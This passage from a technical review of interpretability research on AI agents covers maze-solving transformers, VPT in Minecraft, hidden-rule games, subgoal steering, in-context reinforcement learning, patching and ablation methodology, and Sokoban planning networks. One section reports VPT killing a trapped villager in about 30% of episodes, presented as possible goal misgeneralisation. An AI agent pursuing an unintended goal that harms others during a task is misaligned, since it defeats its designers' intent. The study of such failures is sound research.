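Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear probe for each possible wall, using only the residual stream at the last token before the path. In the best models the probes were more than 90% accurate, usually at layer 2, so most of the maze could be decoded from a single token. The outer walls are always present, which slightly inflates this average. A smaller model trained only on mazes without forks never formed a clear map, yet it reached the target in 87% of such mazes. One of its heads attended mainly to squares one open step from the current position. All of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers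 leave ablations to future work.

Spies and colleagues ran the missing interventions on two six-layer models that solved about 95% of their mazes. At each semicolon, several first-layer heads attend one or three tokens back, where the two squares of the preceding pair are. In the model nicknamed Stan, one of these heads attends mostly to squares that would be white on a chessboard, and another mostly to those that would be black. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so together the heads can copy both ends of a connection to the semicolon.

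The sparse autoencoder that Spies and colleagues trained on the residual stream just after this layer gave matching results. In the second model, Terry, each connection had its own feature. Stan used a specific feature for each connection together with a general feature for semicolons. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps along a single probe direction failed. Replacing a head's output with its average from mazes that lacked a connection also changed that connection's features.

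Spies and colleagues then switched individual features on or off and checked whether the model took the path that the altered maze required. Switching a feature on could make the model use a connection that was not in its prompt. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removal test was not a fair one because it needed mazes that Stan could not solve even without an edit. They had more connections than the mazes in Stan's training data.

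Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Removals may also be harder because the two squares are still in the prompt, so later heads might read the connection from there after the semicolon's copy is removed. Blocking attention to those two tokens during a removal would test this.

These edits show that the models use a map, but not how they represent the target or why they sometimes walk through walls. A model's map might be wrong, or the model might fail to follow a correct one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates these cases for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model acting in gridworlds, by decoding a map from the model's activations and checking whether the model's moves make sense on that map. The same check would suit the maze models.

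A network may also not need to represent a goal separately if the goal stays the same throughout training. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained one- and two-layer transformers to predict random walks that must end at a set square after 20 steps. These models do not seek reward, but they have to combine position with time remaining, as an agent with a deadline would. Probes could read position and time remaining after the first attention layer, and later layers turned them into probabilities for the next move.

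The probes recovered position divided by the number of steps taken, $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$, along with the logarithm of time. A head that attends equally to every past move would produce the first two automatically, because they are the average of those moves, so this map may require very little learning. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well without forming such a map as a separate stage. In two of the three versions of the task, the endpoint never changes, so the network can build it into the way it converts position into a move, and there is no goal variable to find.

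### What VPT remembers in Minecraft

VPT (Video PreTraining) is a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft from images of the screen. It first learned to predict players' actions in 70,000 hours of video, then learned to make a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. It succeeds about 2% of the time. Success takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the agent's attention covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) investigated how it keeps track of such a long task.

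Its heads attend mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few older key-frames, such as the frame where a block breaks or a message about a new stone pickaxe appears. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the key-frames indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, but they call this speculative.

With its memory reset at every step, leaving only the current frame, the agent barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. The agent clearly depends on memory, but this test removes the recent frames along with the key-frames, so it cannot show what the key-frames contribute. Blocking attention to the key-frames alone would be more informative.

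A temporary loss of memory did less damage. Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 consecutive frames with solid red while the agent was at a tree. Once the picture returned, the probability of attacking rose to nearly 100% within a few frames, while the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. So the agent needs little memory to decide to attack when a tree is straight ahead.

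### The villager and attention head 0.9

Jucys and colleagues also placed a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and kept it still with invisible barriers. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation.

There may be a simpler explanation. The researchers say the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk, so it could still have been trying to get wood. A preliminary experiment fits this explanation. When the agent could attack only if it gave attacking a probability of at least 99%, it left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree, so it was probably less certain about the villager. The rule is not much of a fix, because the agent later got stuck trying to dig. The villager case shows that the agent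 tends to attack things that look like trunks under leaves, but not whether the network represents wood, or anything else, as a goal.

In 2023, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues ablated each of VPT's 64 heads, one at a time, by replacing its output with its average. According to Jucys and colleagues, ablating head 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0) significantly changed the logit for attacking relative to not attacking, but the agent could still complete its task as well as before. This head nearly always attends to the previous frame.

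Jucys and colleagues also ablated the heads at a finer scale. They recorded a 15-second episode with the villager, replayed the same frames, and set each of the heads' 8,192 individual outputs to zero in turn. In a frame they examined closely, the most influential outputs in layer 0 again belonged to head 0.9. Across the episode, though, zeroing an output had a meaningful effect only when the agent was undecided about attacking.

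The softmax may be part of the reason. Lowering the attack logit by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but reduces 99.99% only to 99.93%. Jucys and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they saw almost the same pattern in log-probabilities. However, the logarithm of a probability near 1 also barely changes, so their check is informative only when attacking is very unlikely. Plotting the change in logits would settle the question.

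Head 0.9 therefore contributes to the agent's tendency to favor some actions. Ablating it also shows why a large change in logits may not affect an agent's success, since the action may already have been certain or other parts of the network may compensate.

### Inferring a hidden rule from feedback

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent has to discover what it should do. It sees a board of nine objects and puts them into four buckets one at a time. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used two rules, both of which depend only on shape:

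| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent is a six-layer transformer that can attend to the current board and up to eight previous rounds. It first learned to copy successful moves from a scripted program and then trained on reward with an actor-critic method, so it is not a clean example of a sequence model for comparison with actor-critic networks. Tan and colleagues froze its weights before the analysis, so any adaptation within an episode must come from the history in its context.

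In the example episodes, the agent starts with a move that fits rule 2. If the environment accepts the move, the agent keeps following that rule. Otherwise, it switches to rule 1. The board gives no clue to the rule, so no agent could do better on the first move, and an ideal agent would average half a mistake per episode.

This probe-and-switch strategy requires memory, but the agent may not have to remember the original probe for long. No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so any accepted move reveals the rule. After its first success, the agent could check its latest accepted move each time instead.

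Tan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves. For each concept, such as "the agent chose a star" or "the agent chose bucket 2", they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. Recall, the share of decisions with the concept in which at least one selected feature was active, averaged 0.785 for the four shapes and 1.000 for the four buckets.

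Tan and colleagues pool the features, which makes the perfect score for buckets less impressive than it sounds. Suppose four features are all active on the same 100 decisions with the concept, and each is also active on 25 decisions without it. Each feature then has a precision of 80%. If their mistakes never overlap, the group is active on 100 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, so its precision is only 50%. The real figures show this effect, with a pooled precision of 0.722 for shapes and 0.513 for buckets. When any of a bucket's features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only about half the time.

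The scores also don't show that the network represents the rule itself. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the action, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's action logits, so the training should produce features that correspond to actions.

Some individual features are more suggestive. One was most active when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent successfully moved a square to bucket 2, which only rule 1 allows. But a shape and its correct bucket together determine the rule, so a feature for "rule 1" is hard to distinguish from one for "square to bucket 2".

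A better place to look for the rule is the token where the agent has received feedback but not yet selected an object. A probe there could test for the rule before the action reveals it. Editing along the probe's direction should then make the agent use the other rule for every shape. Tan and colleagues' episodes show memory in the agent's behaviour, but they did not intervene on any features, so they show only that the features correlate with the agent's actions.

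### Steering a model towards a chosen subgoal

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest causal evidence of goals in this group of studies. The researchers recorded agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goal labels. To predict an agent's next action well, a model had to infer from the agent's movements which colour the agent was heading for.

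Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a gridworld task and a state-space model on a simulated four-legged robot. In the gridworld, linear probes could decode the current subgoal from the residual stream, starting at about layer 4 of 6. Their predictions became more confident as an agent's movements gave more evidence of the subgoal.

To test whether they could set the subgoal, they froze the model and trained a small matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal $g$. While the matrix for a subgoal is switched on, it changes the residual stream at one layer:

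$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The researchers then gave the models longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that had never appeared in training. When they switched on the right matrices in the right order, the models solved these tasks with a high success rate. Sampling actions from the unedited model succeeded about once in a million attempts, but the comparison is uneven because only the edited model was given the correct order.

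The edits worked best near the middle of the network, but the probes still worked well at the final layer. This makes sense if the later layers convert a subgoal into individual moves, since an edit near the output would come too late to affect that conversion. The layer where a probe does best may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

This result comes closest to meeting the standard for a goal, because one edit sends the agent to a chosen destination across different layouts and for many steps. It is less clear whether the unedited model pursues subgoals in the same way, because Kobayashi and colleagues trained each matrix on examples of the behaviour they wanted. A matrix could therefore produce that behaviour through a mechanism the unedited model doesn't use.

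They have some evidence against this. A second network, trained without subgoal labels, learned to generate such matrices and to switch between them almost exactly when the recorded agents changed subgoals. When they trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, this structure mostly disappeared. The original model's training on action prediction therefore seems to have organised its activations around subgoals.

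Patching would be a more direct test, because it uses activations that the model produces itself. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) patched a transformer that predicts sequences from interacting agents. It replaced the representation of an agent's beliefs with one from a different history, and the transformer then predicted the next token of that other history almost as well as an unpatched transformer predicts the next token of its own. For subgoals, a researcher could copy the subgoal component from a run where the agent is heading for blue into one where it is heading for red, and check whether the agent goes to blue instead.

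### Learning from rewards in the context window

Some transformers learn a new task from a record of past actions and rewards in their context, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One way to produce it is to train a transformer on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of exploration. The resulting model, called a decision-pretrained transformer, takes actual past rewards as input instead of a requested return.

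In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer model of this kind on 5-by-5 gridworlds with a hidden reward. The squares of each new gridworld had new random vectors, so the model had to infer the layout from the record. After seeing the reward once, the model took a nearly optimal path to it. If the record contained only a roundabout route, the model found a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

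By the second layer, probes could read the agent's position to within about one square, as well as the angle from there to the reward. Fang and Rajan then blocked attention from the current state to selected memories. In the second layer, blocking memories near the agent or the reward made the agent's choices worse, but blocking memories from the middle of the route did not, although a model that planned by stepping through the route would need them. They conclude that the model places the agent and the reward on a map, calculates the angle between them and moves in that direction.

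The blocking shows which memories the model needs. Nobody edited the angle itself to see whether the agent turned, so the evidence for that step comes from probes, which can mislead. A probe for value, meaning expected future reward, was accurate in these gridworlds, but it was more accurate when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of by the moves the agent could make. It was therefore probably decoding the map's layout rather than value.

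The same type of model used a different method in branching mazes. Of 127 locations, only the six on the path from the root to the reward call for a left or right turn, and everywhere else the best move is back towards the root. The model appears to mark its memories of locations on this path before it has to choose. When Fang and Rajan let the last layer attend only to memories of the current location, the model's choices were unaffected, but they got worse when the marked memories were also excluded. This is good causal evidence that the model stores useful results in its memories, though not that it represents value, which probes could decode only within two or three steps of the reward.

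Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did find signs of value learning, in the general-purpose language model Llama 3 70B. In a text game, the model made two left-or-right choices per episode and received a reward after the second. Its choices resembled those of Q-learning, a standard method that updates its value estimates $Q$ using the temporal difference error:

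$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward just received, plus the best estimated value available next (discounted by $\gamma$), minus the previous estimate. One sparse autoencoder feature in block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Zeroing it made the model play significantly worse and less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in that block that had the lowest correlation with the error did not make the model's play less like Q-learning.

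In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5-by-5 grid. Removing four features whose correlation with the error was at least 0.75 made its predictions clearly worse, while removing weakly correlated features had little effect.

This is the strongest causal result on value in a model that learns from rewards in its context, but the controls are a little weak because the features with low correlations, like the random features in the Maia-2 experiment, may have been mostly inactive. A correlation of 0.58 also accounts for only about a third of the variation, and Demircan and colleagues picked the feature because it had the highest correlation. The model evidently uses something related to surprise about rewards, but it is less certain that it computes the temporal difference error itself.

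*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) instead set a language model's activations at the tokens containing reward scores to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the scores still influenced the model's probabilities. The influence fell most when late layers were zeroed and hardly at all when early ones were. The weak effect in early layers is surprising because erasing a score before later layers can use it should reduce its influence at least as much. The result would make sense if the ablation removed only what each layer adds.

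Good performance alone would not identify any of these mechanisms. In theory, an ideal decision-pretrained transformer behaves like Thompson sampling, which draws a guess about the rewards from its current beliefs and takes the best action under that guess. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* using bandits, simple tasks where each action has an unknown average reward. Shuffling the record of past actions and rewards should not affect such a sampler, since the evidence stays the same. But shuffling systematically changed the transformers' action probabilities, even in models that earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling.

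## Checking an explanation against the agent's behaviour

Many findings so far rest on one kind of intervention, measured at one step. A correct explanation of an agent should also hold over whole episodes, under other kinds of intervention, and in situations the researcher did not use to find it. Most published advice on such tests concerns single predictions by language models, so some of it needs adapting for agents.

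### Whole episodes

A change in action preferences at one step may not affect the outcome. Ablating VPT's head 0.9, for example, shifted the attack logit but didn't change the agent's success. In other tasks, small changes accumulate over many steps. If one mistake ends the episode and an ablation raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 5% per step, the chance of surviving 20 steps falls from 82% to 36%.

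Checking an explanation takes many episodes, because most agents sample their actions. Jucys and colleagues ran VPT about 100 times from the same starting point between two villagers under leaves. It went to each villager about half the time, but in several runs it ran past both, and once it turned round and left. In another test, they gave the agent logs to see when it would make a crafting table. On the first try it picked up the logs and dropped them, and it did this again only after over 500 more episodes.

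Suppose ablating one attention head lowers the rate at which VPT kills the villager from 30% to 20%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 290 episodes with the ablation and 290 without. At roughly 15 minutes of processor time per episode, testing that one head takes about 145 hours. Jucys and colleagues therefore compared action probabilities on replayed frames. This is a sensible way to find candidate heads, but the most important ones still need testing in whole episodes. Gridworld episodes take far less processor time, so running whole episodes is practical there.

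### Consistent histories

A sequence model receives its own past as input, so an edit to one token can contradict the others. Changing a single return token implies a reward that the agent never received. Removing a gem from one frame also creates a contradiction if the return-to-go still falls at the step where the agent collected it.

It is easy to overlook when an edited input contradicts the agent's past actions. Suppose a researcher swaps MemoryDT's instruction after the agent has turned towards the matching object. The edited history contains a wrong turn, which may make the model imitate the noisier of the two agents whose recordings it was trained on. Any change in the next action could come from the new instruction or from the apparent mistake.

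Bloom and Bailey avoided this by ending each test just before the turn. Until then the best route is the same for either instruction, so swapping the instruction produces a history that could occur in a real episode. No real episode has three instructions, so tests that add decoys are weaker evidence about how the network behaves in ordinary episodes.

Where possible, the researcher should change the board in the simulator and record a new run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared realistic swaps, such as one landmark for another, with random noise added to the input. In a test of factual recall, noise made the middle layers' peak effect appear two to five times higher. In another task, a head that earlier work had found helpful seemed harmful under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms,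 and they recommend realistic swaps.

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two runs, so the choice of swap also determines what it can find. Changing MemoryDT's instruction reveals components that respond to the instruction, and changing the targets reveals those that respond to the layout. Changing both leaves the correct turn the same, so there may be almost no difference in the logits for patching to restore, even though both inputs have changed.

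### Choosing a replacement

An ablation can replace a component's output with zero, an average, or the component's output from another episode (resampling). The choice can change the conclusion. In an invented example, an agent with a ball ahead chooses between moving forward and turning right. One head contributes −5 to the preference for forward when a ball is ahead and −1 otherwise. A ball is ahead in a fifth of recorded steps, so the head's average contribution is −1.8. The rest of the network contributes +1.5, so the total is −3.5 and the agent turns right. Replacing the head's output with zero raises the total to +1.5, and the agent moves forward. Replacing it with the average gives −0.3, and the agent still turns right.

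| Replacement for the head's output | Head's contribution | Total | Probability of forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact agent) | −5 | −3.5 | 3% |
| Zero | 0 | +1.5 | 82% |
| Average over all steps | −1.8 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Output from a step with a clear square ahead | −1 | +0.5 | 62% |

If the agent always takes its most probable action, it hits the ball under zero ablation but not under average ablation. A researcher using the average might conclude that the head isn't needed to avoid balls. Zero ablation exaggerates the head's role because it also removes the −1 that the head contributes everywhere. The average, −1.8, still contains a fifth of the ball's effect, and the head never outputs that value on a real step. Substituting the head's output from a clear square removes exactly the ball's effect.

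Joseph Bloom found that zero and average ablations gave similar results in the one-layer agent, and Jucys and colleagues found no large differences between the two methods in VPT. This agreement is reassuring, though neither study reports ablations that substitute outputs from other episodes.

The result also depends on which episodes supply the replacement outputs. If those episodes all ran at a requested return of 0.90, the replacement outputs still carry that request, and a head that only brings in the return will seem to have no effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a similar case in a small transformer built by hand. One connection carried only token positions, which were the same for every input. Zeroing it destroyed information the model needed, while resampling changed nothing. Whether the connection belongs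 in the explanation therefore depends on whether working out position counts as part of the task.

### Patching in both directions

Redundancy can also make an important head look irrelevant. Suppose two heads detect balls and either is enough to stop the agent. Replacing one head's output with its output from a run without a ball has no effect, because the other head still stops the agent. But copying either head's output from a run with a ball into a run without one does stop the agent. If the agent stops only when both heads detect a ball, replacing either output prevents the stop, and copying in only one has no effect.

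*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises treating the two directions of patching as separate tests. Disrupting a component in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether the component is necessary, and copying it from that run into one without the behaviour tests whether it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, gives the same guidance and warns that zero ablation always takes a network outside its normal activations. Patching in both directions would also be an easy check on MemoryDT's unexplained return patch.

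Backup components may compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out more broadly in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a head's importance can depend on which other heads are present, so it is worth ablating suspected backups together.

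### Problems with the restored logit difference

The restored logit difference compares only two actions, so it can look good when the agent does something else entirely. Here is another invented example, in which a researcher patches an activation from a key run into a ball run:

| Run | Left logit | Right logit | Forward logit | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
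| Key | 4 | 0 | 1 | +4 |
| Ball, after the patch | −2 | −4 | 1 | +2 |

The patch restores 6 of the 8-point gap, or 75%, but the agent now moves forward 95% of the time.

Damage to the network can also raise the score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that making the output more uniform usually lowers the wrong answer's logit, which raises the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that removed all preference between left and right would score 50%. In the MemoryDT layout where the agent tends to look back, such a patch would score about 101%, because the agent has almost no preference between the two turns even when the instruction is a key.

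The score is also unstable when the original gap is small. Suppose a patch restores 4.5 points of a 6-point gap on one board, and moves the difference by 1 point on another, where the gap is 0.1. The scores are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Dividing the total change by the total gap instead gives 90%. Miller and colleagues found individual examples with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so researchers should report the raw differences and say how they averaged them.

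Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several measures and checking the individual logits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a useful addition because it compares the probabilities of all the actions and would expose the unwanted forward move. Probabilities alone are less informative when an action is nearly certain, and Zhang and Nanda found that measuring only probabilities can miss components that make performance worse.

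### Controls

A random direction is a common control for an edit, but often a weak one. In MemoryDT's 256 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction, so an edit along it may hardly affect anything the network uses. The random features in the Maia-2 experiment had a similar weakness, since most were probably inactive. A stricter control is an equally large edit along a direction that the network uses for something unrelated to the action.

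A behaviour clone helps test claims about the return. If a head in the agent appears to combine the return with the observation, but a clone has a similar head with the same effect, the agent's head may be responding only to the observation. For this comparison, the clone should have the same architecture and data as the agent, unlike the much smaller clone in *Decision Transformer Pocket*.

Retraining the model with a different random seed shows whether a mechanism is a quirk of one network. Jucys and colleagues studied a single VPT checkpoint, which they compare to a biology lab with a single rat. Other versions might perform equally well in normal play but react differently to the villager.

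Researchers also need to test an explanation on layouts they did not use to find it. For the one-layer agent, they could choose the important heads using half the boards and test them on the rest. MemoryDT has only four layouts, but Bloom and Bailey found the instruction direction from the model's weights before testing it on all four. This left less room for choosing a direction to fit the results.

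### Circuit faithfulness

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how much of that behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside it. One common measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

A score above 100% is not necessarily good. In Bloom's one-layer agent, the observation's own vector usually favours moving forward and the heads oppose it. A proposed circuit for moving forward that left out the heads might score over 100%, but an agent running only that circuit would walk into balls.

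Miller and colleagues tested the well-known GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original test gave a faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable versions of the test, such as replacing connections instead of whole components, or replacing them at every token, gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average can hide many failures. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the exact procedure and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

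Kadem and Zheng describe two tests of a circuit. Removing it should destroy the behaviour, and removing everything else should leave the behaviour intact. A good circuit should also have few unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned such requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

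A circuit can preserve the agent's behaviour without working the way the researcher thinks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory of explanations that faithfully simplify a network. A test in this tradition changes a variable in the explanation and the corresponding activation in the network, then checks whether the explanation and the network produce the same result. The claim that MemoryDT computes an exact exclusive-or fails such a test, because reversing the instruction direction does not always reverse the turn.

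### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation of what each part of a circuit does. The researcher first states which information each component carries. The method then replaces each component's activation with one from a random input that matches on that information, and does the same for everything feeding into the component. Activations that are irrelevant under the explanation come from any random input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

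Suppose a researcher claims that one head in MemoryDT carries only the instruction, and that a later MLP combines it with the layout and the request. To test this in an episode where the instruction is a key, the researcher can replace the head's output with its output from any other episode with a key, whatever the layout or request in that episode. If the agent then starts turning the wrong way, the head may also have been carrying information about the layout or the request.

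Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences of text. The usual simple explanation recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a more detailed one recovered 86%. For a model that checks whether parentheses balance, the score fell from 88% to 72% as the explanation became more specific, because more specific claims permit more replacements.

The method can't distinguish properties that always occur together, so in Dynamic Obstacles "detects the goal" and "detects green" would pass equally well. It also requires exact matches, which are rare when return-to-go is continuous. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out components opposing the behaviour.

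One of the method's developers later wrote that it was unclear what the percentages mean, and suggested judging explanations partly by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Bloom and Bailey's decoys are a good example of such a test.

### The checks in published studies

Karvonen, Spies and colleagues, and Kobayashi and colleagues tested internal edits over whole games, paths or tasks. In VPT, the ablation of head 0.9 and the memory resets were tested over whole episodes, but Jucys and colleagues measured the effects of their finer ablations of single attention outputs on replayed frames. Bloom and Bailey measured the effects of their edits to MemoryDT at a single decision.

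| Study | Whole episodes | Realistic inputs | Replacement or edit | Measure | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom, one-layer agent | Informal play | Yes | Average; zero was similar | Action logits and probabilities | Later repeat with a better encoding |
| *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, patching | No | Yes; every return token changed | Activations from another run | Left minus right | None reported; one layout |
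| Bloom and Bailey, MemoryDT | No | Swap yes, decoys no | Decoys; edited direction | Left minus right | Four layouts; second model; no random direction |
| Tanaka and colleagues, return alignment | Yes | Yes | Parts left out before training | Error in obtained return | Standard decision transformer |
| Jiao and colleagues, Maia-2 | No | Yes | Amplified features; retrained output layer | Share of best moves | Random features; held-out positions |
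| Karvonen, chess model | Yes | Yes, except random openings | Skill vector added or subtracted | Win rate; legal moves | Opposite edit; no random vector |
| Spies and colleagues, mazes | Yes, whole paths | Edits contradict the prompt | Features switched on or off | Path taken | Second model |
| Jucys and colleagues, VPT | Memory resets and behaviour tests; not single-output ablations | Recorded frames for ablations | Zero; average was similar | Attack probability | One checkpoint |
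| Kobayashi and colleagues, subgoals | Yes | Yes | Trained matrices | Success rate | New subgoal orders; jointly trained model |

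## Are sequence-model agents easier to interpret than actor-critic networks?

There are four reasons to expect a decision transformer to be easier to interpret than an actor-critic network. Its components' outputs add up in a residual stream, it is similar enough to a language model that analysts can reuse the same tools, they can compare behaviours by changing its return token, and it has no critic to explain. No one has tested the claim directly. But the most complete account of how an agent of MemoryDT's size works describes an actor-critic network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

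### A maze agent that looked hard to interpret

In February 2023, Alex Turner commented on Joseph Bloom's first post that a team was studying an agent that solves mazes. Bloom asked about the pros and cons of studying decision transformers instead of actor-critic agents, and suggested looking for analogous circuits in both. Turner described the maze agent's architecture as "mech-int-ungodly". It had 16 convolutional layers (the later paper counts 15) and took raw pixels as input, and the team couldn't split a residual stream into contributions from attention heads.

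A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. It outputs a set of channels, each a grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the image, and that layout helped a lot with interpretation.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with PPO on mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. They examined a layer about halfway through the network that has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location.

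They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most probable action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, though they must carry something else too.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. On 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are per-step figures, so the chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away is only 1.3% at 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695.

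Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Subtracting the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding that difference had no effect. The team found information about a goal in the network and could partly control the agent with it, but did not work out how the network computes the cheese's location or turns it into moves.

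### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Three papers with an author in common studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture for this game. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels in the shape of the board, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. It learns from reward and has no built-in model of the game.

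Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model-free agent plans ahead. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. Probes given only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares helped little, so the agent seems to store its plan square by square. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely.

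To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
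|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were only 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The results for random directions also had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five attempts. Still, the edits specified only the first move of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest, as one would expect of an agent that plans.

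*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard difficult levels. The researchers' probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to change the probe's output moved the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Similar edits using a probe for the agent's own movements succeeded much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7%.

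They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so it probably circles to gain time for planning. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and are unsure whether the agent compares complete plans.

### How the agent builds a plan

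Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later explained much of the planning process from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labeled 75. They call 59 of these path channels. A typical path channel is active on the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction, so an analyst can read the plan without a probe.

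To check the labels, they erased the information a set of channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing it in the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

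In a simplified example of how a plan forms, a box is in column 1 and its target is in column 5 of the same row, so the agent has to push the box right from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4.

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel at column 1, where the box is, and at column 4, next to the target.
2. Other kernels spread this activation one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target. Columns 2 and 3 become active and the path is complete.
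3. If there is a wall in the way, the channel becomes negative there. The same kernels spread the negative value back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two routes leave the box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

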